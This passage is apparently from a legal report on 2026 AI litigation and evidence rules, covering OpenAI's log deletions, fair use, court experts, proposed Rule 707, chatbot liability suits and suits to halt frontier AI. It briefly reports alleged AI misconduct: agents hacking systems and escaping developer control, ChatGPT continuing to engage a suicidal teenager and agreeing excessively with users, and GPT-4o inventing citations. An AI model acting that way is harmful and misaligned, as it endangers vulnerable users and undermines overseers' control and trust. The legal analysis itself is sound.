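The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court in July to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They mainly complain that OpenAI kept deleting logs after it was sued, and even after Wang's order. As a result, more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample no longer existed when OpenAI went to produce them, so it substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 percent of the sample, although their own figures come to nearly 9. They say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had browsed the web, and that the remaining redactions, which cover some of their names and web addresses, made copies harder to find.

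Replacing 9 percent of the sample would not by itself make a tiny rate large. Even if verbatim copies had been ten times as common in the lost conversations as in the rest, the overall rate would rise only from 1.2 to about 2.1 per million. The effect on results for browsing conversations could be greater, because they are a small part of the sample and the older logs contain none.

The conversations that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew a sample are a more serious problem, because nobody can estimate their contents from the logs that remain. Someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the chat or choose a temporary one. OpenAI also compressed tens of billions of logs, which made it hard to search them all. Compression need not bias a sample, though, since engineers can pick compressed records at random and unpack them.

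The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. Its engineer Vincent Monaco had said in sworn statements that OpenAI would have to build a way to search the logs for particular content, at great expense. After Monaco's second round of questioning in April 2026, the publishers said that OpenAI had been working on the problem since before ChatGPT's launch, under the name Project Giraffe, and that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations with users' details removed. OpenAI had told the court that these conversations were copies from the same body of data as the sample, and were incomplete and unrepresentative. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion. Wang found that objections and unresponsive answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" Monaco's first round of questioning, but she has not adopted the publishers'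 wider account.

*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes the Daily News's lawyer, Steven Lieberman, who wants the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence". One proposed penalty is a formal finding that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. US courts can impose such findings on a party that disobeys discovery orders. This finding would describe the evidence poorly, though, because the publishers' own experts found very few verbatim copies. Barring OpenAI from using the sample would fit the alleged misconduct better, since OpenAI would lose the benefit of data it had damaged and nobody would have to treat an untested claim as true. The motion was still pending in September, so the publishers asked for summary judgment over chatbot outputs only against Microsoft.

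### Capability or ordinary use

OpenAI wants Stein to look mainly at what users receive. It relies on the Google Books case, in which the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind him, held that how much of a work reaches the public matters more than how much is copied internally. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) similarly argues that a court should measure how transformative a model is by its outputs "under realistic conditions".

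This approach makes sense for market harm. A reader who would need thousands of prompts to recover part of an article will probably pay for it instead. Judging a product by its worst output would also penalise developers for rare failures that no customer sees. In *Getty*, the English judge likewise disregarded prompts that real users would not write.

But the outputs of ordinary use change whenever the developer changes a filter, and nobody can tell from the logs what would happen if the developer removed the filter or someone leaked the weights. Prompts that seem contrived can also become part of ordinary use. The publishers point to customised versions of ChatGPT that other people have built, with names such as "NYTimesGPT" and "Remove Paywall", which let a user run someone else's elaborate instructions with a click. And the logs hardly matter if the legal question is whether the weights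 contain a copy.

The Google Books court considered how much text the plaintiffs' experts managed to extract, which is the 16 percent figure OpenAI quotes, so the decision does not support ignoring capability altogether. A judge following that approach would ask how much of a particular work a determined person could get, how much effort it would take and whether the result could replace the original. The forced extractions are relevant to the first two questions and the logs to the third. OpenAI's comparison of its 4.4 percent with Google's 16 is incomplete because 4.4 percent is an average over many articles, and the publishers can point to the articles that were extracted most fully.

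### Market evidence and the struck report

The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT has taken readers from the publishers, which even a perfect count of copied passages would not measure. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individuals' browsing before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect on visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says that the publishers' experts criticised this analysis but produced none of their own. The publishers answer that OpenAI has the burden of proving fair use. They also cite Microsoft's internal figures, which are redacted from public view, on how much less often people click through to the publishers' sites from its chatbot than from its search engine.

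They also argue market dilution, the theory that Judge Chhabria set out in *Kadrey*. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices. That is plausible, since it works out to roughly $10 per million tokens, but a low production cost does not show that anyone reads the articles instead of a newspaper.

On 6 October 2026, Stein barred the authors from relying on *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*, a study of their market by their expert Tuhin Chakrabarty and others. He also struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) explains that he granted the request "without opposition" because the authors had announced four days earlier that they would no longer use the study. The defendants had alleged that the authors' lawyers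 funded the study, which the authors and the researchers denied under oath. Stein did not decide who was right or assess the study's methods under *Daubert*. The order therefore does not support the view that dilution studies are unreliable, and it leaves the plaintiffs' other evidence of market harm in place.

### The government and the friends of the court

On 3 September the US Department of Justice backed the fair use defence, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, arguments from people and organisations that are not parties to the case. The technical claims in these briefs are not evidence, because nobody questions the writers under oath.

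Several of the briefs describe what training does. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, quotes the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, as saying that developers analyse works and do not copy them for anyone to consume. This describes the purpose of training fairly but leaves out memorization. Three computer scientists, Mike Knoop, Daniel Lowd and Douglas Schmidt, filed a joint brief that also supports fair use. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance makes the mostly legal and economic arguments that training is not transformative and that a market for licences already exists.

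The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It considers training the models behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. Stein could adopt that distinction without deciding how much the models have memorized, although he would still need to know which answers came from browsing. He had not ruled on summary judgment by 11 November, when Hendrix wrote. In March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026) had noted that the parties' timetable made a decision in 2026 unlikely.

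## Rules and aids for judging technical evidence

The experts who searched OpenAI's logs all worked for one side or the other. A federal judge who wants other help can appoint an expert or an adviser, refer part of the case to a special master, have the parties give a tutorial on the technology, or consult a manual written for judges.

### Help from outside the parties' experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert witness, as Judge Neff did in *Gissantaner*. The judge can ask both sides for nominations. In most civil cases the parties share the fee.

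| Who helps | What they do | What the parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed under Rule 706 | Reports findings and may testify | Question the expert under oath and call their own |
| Special master | Manages part of the case or recommends findings | Object, and usually get a fresh decision from the judge |
| Technical adviser | Explains the subject to the judge, often in private | Usually very little, since the adviser is not a witness |
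| The parties, in a tutorial | Teach the judge the basics before a ruling | Give their own account and hear the other side's |

Few judges appoint their own experts. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges in the early 1990s, only a fifth of the 431 who replied had ever appointed an expert under the rule, although nearly nine in ten thought that one could be helpful in some cases. Many saw an appointment as an extraordinary step for cases where the parties' experts had failed to inform the court. The survey is old, but judges in the generative AI copyright suits also seem to have relied on the parties' experts.

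The best-known success with court-appointed experts came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields, who spent two years reviewing the research and found no good evidence that implants cause disease of the immune system or connective tissue. Lawyers for both sides questioned them on video so that courts around the country could use the testimony. This approach suits a question that recurs in thousands of cases much better than the question of whether one model has memorized one novel.

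Judges appoint special masters in well under 1 percent of civil cases, mostly to manage discovery or carry out a judgment, as in the Idaho care-budget case. They appoint technical advisers even less often. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court let a judge consult an economist privately about an injured child's future earnings, but called such an adviser a "near-to-last resort". The parties do not hear private advice, so they cannot correct mistakes in it.

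Tutorials avoid that problem, and Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, was known for them. When Oakland and San Francisco sued oil companies over climate change, he gave both sides a list of questions, including what had caused the ice ages, and held a session on the science in March 2018. Chevron's lawyer accepted the UN climate panel's conclusion that people are warming the planet. Alsup then dismissed the suits on legal grounds, writing that the science was not in dispute. An appeals court later vacated the dismissal because it doubted his jurisdiction. A tutorial can show that the parties agree on the science, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement because the speakers are usually not under oath.

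Alsup also programmed as a hobby. During the 2012 trial of *Oracle v. Google*, he told Oracle's lawyer that he had written code like the nine-line function in dispute "a hundred times before". His skill helped him judge how little the function was worth. But his main ruling, that copyright did not cover the structure of Oracle's programming interface, was reversed on appeal. His skill could not protect that ruling because the issue was a question of law.

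### The Reference Manual

Most judges cannot program, and the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* is meant to help them ask experts the right questions. The third edition dates from 2011. The law firm Dechert reports that the fourth came out on 31 December 2025, and the legal blogger Bexis puts its length at 1,682 pages. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, lists guides to computer science and artificial intelligence among the additions.

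Baker and Hobart (2025), two law teachers at Syracuse University, one of them a former judge, wrote the AI chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*. In an earlier, shorter guide, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, they and Mittelsteadt recommend that judges be able to say how a court is using AI, whether the person finding the facts understands its limits, whether it is reliable for the issue at hand, and whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. The Wisconsin justices in *Loomis* could not have answered the question about reliability, because the state had not completed a study of COMPAS.

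The manual does not bind anyone, but lawyers on both sides cite it. A judge can learn from a general guide to ask for an error rate, but still needs somebody who knows the method to notice that an expert used prompts too short to extract a novel.

### Proposed Rule 707

The reliability test in Rule 702 applies to experts. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and tells the jury that the program matched it to the defendant. The officer knows how to use the program but not how often it is wrong, and does not claim to be an expert. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such testimony, or to computer output that a party introduces with only a certificate of authenticity.

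Furman chairs the committee that drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reports that, under the original text, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The text exempted simple scientific instruments. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee's example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis, and that members voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting.

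Public comments on the draft were mixed, Furman reports, and critics disagreed about what was wrong with it:

- **It is unnecessary.** The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert.
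- **It is too broad.** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, a computer printout is "machine-generated evidence".
- **It would backfire.** The foundation also argued, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the text would encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence.

The last objection assumes that courts now keep such evidence out. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". The witness's search is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it covered generative AI and the draft covers much more. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported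 the rule for a similar reason, to stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny human experts face.

The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated and requires a party to give notice before using such evidence. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

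That exception needs care because an officer with a certificate stating a facial recognition program's error rate might not know what the rate implies for a large search, while an expert should. If the program wrongly matched two people once in 100,000 comparisons, a search through a million photographs would still produce about ten false matches. Even if the search also found the right person, a randomly chosen match would have only about a one in eleven chance of being correct.

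The draft's accompanying note also covers systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. It advises judges to exclude such systems' output in most cases, but says an expert can overcome the problem by describing the training and showing that validation studies found few errors. This is sensible, since nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a result, and a well-tested system may be more reliable than a person with a plausible explanation. The note also suggests asking whether independent evaluators have access to the system, which would help defendants who make requests like Corey Pickett's.

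The new definition is also flawed, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, whether or not the system learned from data. Idaho's weighted sum for care budgets would seem to qualify. Despite this breadth, the rule would have changed little in the earlier cases, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing and experts presented the DNA results in *Gissantaner* and *Anderson*.

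The committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until technologists had discussed it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium for that discussion. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. By autumn, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

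A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would require a party who calls an item a deepfake to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve, partly because only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a January 2026 survey had faced such a challenge.

### AI output in three courtrooms

Judges have already excluded AI output under the existing rules, including an enhanced video in *State v. Puloka* (2024). The defendant, charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, claimed self-defence and offered a bystander's phone video that his expert had sharpened with AI software. The expert had experience in video production but no forensic training, and did not know what videos the developer had used to train the software. A forensic analyst for the prosecution testified that the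 enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original.

The software had calculated about fifteen of every sixteen pixels in the enhanced video. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but it typically blends the colours of neighbouring ones. An AI enhancer can add details that were common in its training videos, such as a sharp edge where the camera recorded a blur, and a jury might mistake that edge for a gun. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video under Washington's *Frye* test because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique, but the jury could still see the original. He wrote that the software used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" should be there.

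General acceptance was a rough test here because the answer depends on whose acceptance counts, and film-makers use such software all the time. A more direct test would be to film similar scenes in high resolution, reduce the quality to that of the phone video, enhance the reduced footage and count how often the software adds or removes something important.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, a beneficiary's expert used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of damages. The expert could not recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf tested Copilot by asking it on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a certain fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

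These answers differ by only about 0.3 percent, so the test did not show a large error. But a fixed investment has one value on a given day, and a calculation that changes when repeated is a poor check on another. All three answers could also have been wrong in the same direction, and Schopf could have checked this by calculating the value from the fund's published returns. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the reply was to have experts verify them. This is good advice but almost worthless as evidence, because a chatbot can produce it whether or not its arithmetic is right.

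Schopf found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and rejected the expert's damages figures. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a *Frye* hearing if necessary.

An expert's analysis may be excluded even if the expert can explain how the tool works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites a Delaware patent case, *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), in which a damages expert used two commercial scoring tools. He could not explain the first, and he had weighted the second's inputs equally without any reason to think they mattered equally to a patent's value. The judge excluded both analyses, although the expert could explain the second tool. The committee's papers treat *Weber* and *Jackson* as evidence that courts can apply Rule 702's standards to AI, although *Weber* was a state case decided under *Frye*.

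In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception, in defense of its law against election deepfakes. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and that it had apparently filled in his citation placeholders.

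Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that this was a mistake, but wrote that it "shatters his credibility with this Court". She excluded the whole declaration, which Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, and refused to let the state file a corrected one. The magistrate judge in *Concord* struck only one paragraph over a garbled citation, but that citation referred to a real article. Provinzino's response was harsh, since false citations do not make Hancock's other opinions wrong. But judges depend on citations because they cannot evaluate the science themselves, and an expert who does not check them removes one of the few safeguards judges have.

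### How well judges and jurors assess science

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) interviewed 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* factors, and the results give some reason for concern. Only 5 percent clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable, and only 4 percent clearly understood what an error rate is. Many more understood peer review (71 percent) and general acceptance (82 percent), which require less knowledge of science.

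A judge may understand a concept in an interview but not apply it to a case. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not significantly affect whether the judges would admit the study. In a later experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez (2009), people called for jury service noticed a missing control group but not subtler flaws.

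An extraction test also lacks a control group if it includes no text the model wasn't trained on, and these experiments suggest a judge might not notice unless the other side pointed it out.

Judges also struggle with the kind of probability that DNA software reports. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) gave 167 federal magistrate judges a problem about a barrel that had broken loose and injured someone. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A careless job fails 90 percent of the time and a careful one 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is 90, so:

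odds of carelessness = 1/999 × 90 ≈ 0.09

The probability is about 8 percent. About 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25 percent, but a similar share chose 76 to 100 percent, which is essentially the prosecutor's fallacy from the DNA cases.

Even a risk score that judges understand can have unexpected effects. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a description of a defendant, varying his wealth and whether they saw a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment made judges less likely to jail the richer defendant and more likely to jail the poorer one. The case was hypothetical, so the effect in real courtrooms may differ, but testing only the score's accuracy could not have revealed this effect.

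### Neutral experts, specialist courts and opposing experts

If judges miss flaws, one remedy is an expert who works for neither side. In an experiment by Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files. Those who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they worked for the defence. The gap was larger on the instrument that left more to the scorer's judgment. A neutral expert should therefore help most where the method leaves room for choice, such as which prompts to use or what counts as a match, and least where anyone can repeat the calculation.

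Even a neutral expert can choose a poor test. If a court's only expert had tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Beloved* with short prompts, the court might never have learned that longer ones extract far more of the novel. An opposing expert would have had a reason to try them. It is also hard to find specialists in large language models who have no ties to a developer, a plaintiff or a competing study.

Opposing parties have found some of the most important errors. In Arkansas, questioning by the plaintiffs' lawyers exposed the miscalculation of care hours, and in Idaho the discarded records emerged in discovery. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera (2015) found that cross-examination about a missing control group helped mock jurors recognise the problem. Opponents can only find such errors if they have access to the system and can afford an expert. Eric Loomis had an expert but could not see COMPAS's weights,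 and a neutral expert without access to them would have done no better.

Specialist courts would make it easier for judges to learn from one case to the next. Germany's patent court has judges with scientific or engineering training, and in the United States a single appeals court hears nearly all patent appeals. But patents are one field of law, and machine learning turns up in murder trials, benefit disputes and copyright suits, so a specialist court for all of them would need expertise in each of those fields as well. The disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria over training models on books was mostly about what copyright protects, so a technical background would not have resolved it.

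The research supports a narrower use of neutral experts, for tests that both sides can design and criticise. In the OpenAI litigation, for example, an appointed expert could run each side's matching rules on the same logs and report the results without giving the publishers every user's conversations. Both sides could question the expert and propose further searches. Rule 706 already allows such an appointment, although the appointment would not recover the conversations that OpenAI deleted.

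## What courts can contribute to governing advanced AI

Most of the systems in the earlier cases scored people, identified them or copied their work. Plaintiffs are now also asking courts to decide whether AI systems are safe and, in a few suits, whether developers may keep building more capable ones. The rulings so far mostly concern who may sue, where and on what legal theory, but it is already fairly clear what experts would have to test.

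| Suit | Question about the system | Possible test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, *Raine v. OpenAI* | Did the chatbot's design make it respond dangerously to a person in crisis? | Rerun the recorded conversations with and without the disputed feature | *Garcia* settled; *Raine* is in pretrial proceedings |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Does the screening software disadvantage older applicants? | Compare selection rates job by job; resubmit applications with only the signs of age changed | A preliminary collective action since May 2025 |
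| Public Citizen and others against five developers | How likely are more advanced models to cause a catastrophe? | Tests of hacking and containment cover part of it; no test covers the whole | Filed on 12 November 2026 |

### Chatbots as defective products

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, who had been using the companion chatbot service Character.AI, died by suicide, and she sued the company that runs it, Character Technologies. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. Accounts differ on whether she decided that the chatbot is a product, which matters because sellers can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests that she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability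 Claims* describes the question as open.

Judge Conway treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, because the same weights produce both the tendency and the words. The case settled before she reached the merits.

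In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm and that ChatGPT kept talking to him anyway. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, which could be true even if the parents' count is right.

In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped *Raine* with eleven similar cases over the Raines' opposition and paused all twelve until a judge took charge of the group. By August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman was appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

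The experts in these cases need to show that ChatGPT's design was defective. They don't need to extract anything from it, because the chat records show what it wrote. The plaintiffs object to its memory of personal details, its humanlike manner, its excessive agreement with users and features meant to keep people talking. Under one of California's tests, once the plaintiffs prove that the design contributed to the harm, the company must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

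An expert could test some of this on a preserved copy of GPT-4o, which Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* identifies as the model at issue in these suits. The expert would feed in a recorded conversation up to a critical point, generate the next reply 1,000 times, then repeat this with the memory feature switched off. If the number of dangerous replies fell from 200 to 20, that would show the feature matters. The test has to include the whole conversation up to that point because OpenAI's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, as the company acknowledged in August 2025. A model that passes a test of single questions might still fail after hours of talk.

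But a replay cannot show how the person would have reacted to a different reply, so the plaintiffs would also need evidence from psychiatrists about whether a safer chatbot would have prevented the death.

The proposed alternative also has drawbacks, because ChatGPT has so many users that even a good detector would wrongly flag millions of them. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' memorandum filed with the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI estimated that October that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or about a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million people, 7 million of them wrongly, and still miss about 10,000 people at risk. Seven million false alarms may be acceptable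 if ChatGPT responds with a helpline number, but not if OpenAI calls the police. An expert therefore cannot assess the detector without knowing what happens after it flags someone.

OpenAI raises a different defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Its detection records for his account would be good evidence on whether it could have known, but whether it had a duty to warn is a question of law.

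### Screening software and Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of screening applicants. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

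Mobley does not have to prove that anyone intended to exclude older people, because he can rely on disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The usual first step is to compare selection rates. If the software advances 20 percent of younger applicants and 15 percent of older ones, the ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths that US agencies use as a rough warning sign. Chance could easily explain that gap with 100 applicants in each group, but with 10,000 in each, the gap is more than nine times its standard error. One employer may not have enough applicants for a reliable answer, but Workday has records from many employers.

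Combining those records can create a difference between age groups that doesn't exist at any employer. Suppose 30 percent of applicants advance for one job and 10 percent for another, regardless of age. If three quarters of younger applicants choose the first job and three quarters of older ones choose the second, the combined rates are 25 percent for younger applicants and 15 percent for older ones. An expert has to compare similarly qualified applicants for the same job.

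An expert can also test software more cleanly than a human recruiter, by submitting the same application twice with only the graduation year changed and comparing the scores. A recruiter might notice the duplicate or judge it differently on another day. But this test misses indirect effects, such as a preference for applicants with fewer years of experience, and its result may not apply to employers who configure the software differently. Workday or an employer could also defend a difference in scores by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

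### The suits to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling as of 13 November.

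The nonprofits must first show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits have a reasonable chance on this point.

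They object to five practices, which Bot Mutiny lists. Each would need different evidence:

- **Deploying systems that hack other people's computers:** logs of past attacks, and attempts to reproduce them in an isolated copy of the same network.
- **Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control:** containment tests on the deployed version.
- **Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI:** internal records of how much of the research the models do.
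- **Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence:** a definition precise enough to test, which the court would have to choose.
- **Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks:** a forecast of events that have never happened.

The evidence on hacking is the most concrete. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida, which is suing OpenAI separately, cites a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted attacks on US government websites. Logs could establish what the agents did and what their instructions were, but not how likely a future model is to cause a catastrophe.

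As evidence, the nonprofits quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly. A court can treat a company leader's statement as an admission. But the estimate covers AI's future as a whole, not the risk that Anthropic's next model would add, and Amodei did not derive it from a method with a known error rate. An expert who gave the same number would face hard questions about how they reached it.

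Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In September the state asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, and that request was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but the timing does not prove that the lawsuit was the reason.

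Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal reports that they want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. No existing test can ensure that, so a judge who granted the order would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Florida's request would be easier to enforce, because a judge can check whether outside evaluators exist, what access they had and whether OpenAI followed their recommendations.

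### State safety laws as a source of evidence

New state laws should make some of this evidence easier to get. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state to do so.

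A plaintiff could use a developer's framework to learn which tests it promised, then ask for the results in discovery. California lets developers black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but that exemption does not normally protect the developer's own copy from discovery.

The laws are less useful as a standard of care, the level of caution that negligence law expects. SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own frameworks, so a developer that promises few tests can comply by running few. An audit that checked only for compliance would have the same weakness. But courts can require more caution than is customary in an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having radios that would have warned of a storm, even though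 most tugs didn't carry them. A court could likewise find that a developer was careless even though it followed its framework.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The frameworks may therefore contain nothing about the kind of harm alleged in *Raine*. They are much more relevant to the nonprofits' suit, but only the state's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties. It is unclear whether the nonprofits could enforce SB 53 indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law.

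### Statutory meaning after Loper Bright

Judges have also gained power over what federal agencies can do about AI. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over who pays for observers on fishing boats, the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984. Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now they must determine the best reading themselves, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. Congress can still leave a question to an agency.

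Suppose the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop the release of a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an enormous disaster. The commission can act against a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers. In *LabMD*, a data-security case, it argued that a low probability is enough if the possible harm is large. An appeals court found that reading unreasonable even under *Chevron*, in a preliminary order in 2016. The reading would be even harder to defend now that the Supreme Court has overruled *Chevron*.

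*Loper Bright* did not change how judges review an agency's findings of fact, and judges usually defer to an agency's scientific predictions. The commission's experts might therefore persuade a court to accept the figure of one in 1,000, but the judge alone decides whether that counts as "likely".

The same issue affects screening software. Federal appeals courts have disagreed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's view that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. After *Loper Bright*, the commission's view can support Mobley's position but does not bind the court. *Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts read state laws such as SB 53, but California judges already interpret statutes for themselves and give an agency's view more or less weight depending on the circumstances.

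### Disclosure, questioning and payment

Courts can make developers hand over evidence that researchers and journalists cannot get. OpenAI, for example, produced 20 million conversations under a judge's order. The public may see little of this evidence, because courts often keep trade secrets sealed and a settlement, as in *Garcia*, can end a case before anyone explains the evidence in open court. Regulators with inspection powers can also obtain internal records, but a plaintiff can sue even when a regulator lacks those powers or chooses not to use them.

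Cross-examination then tests how the developer's experts interpret the evidence. Similar questioning exposed the error in Arkansas's software. A developer can publish a safety report without facing such questioning.

Finally, courts can make developers pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* gave every developer a reason to check where its training data comes from. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to extend this incentive to disasters too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability, which would make developers of advanced AI pay for certain harms even if they were careful. He would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much worse ones.

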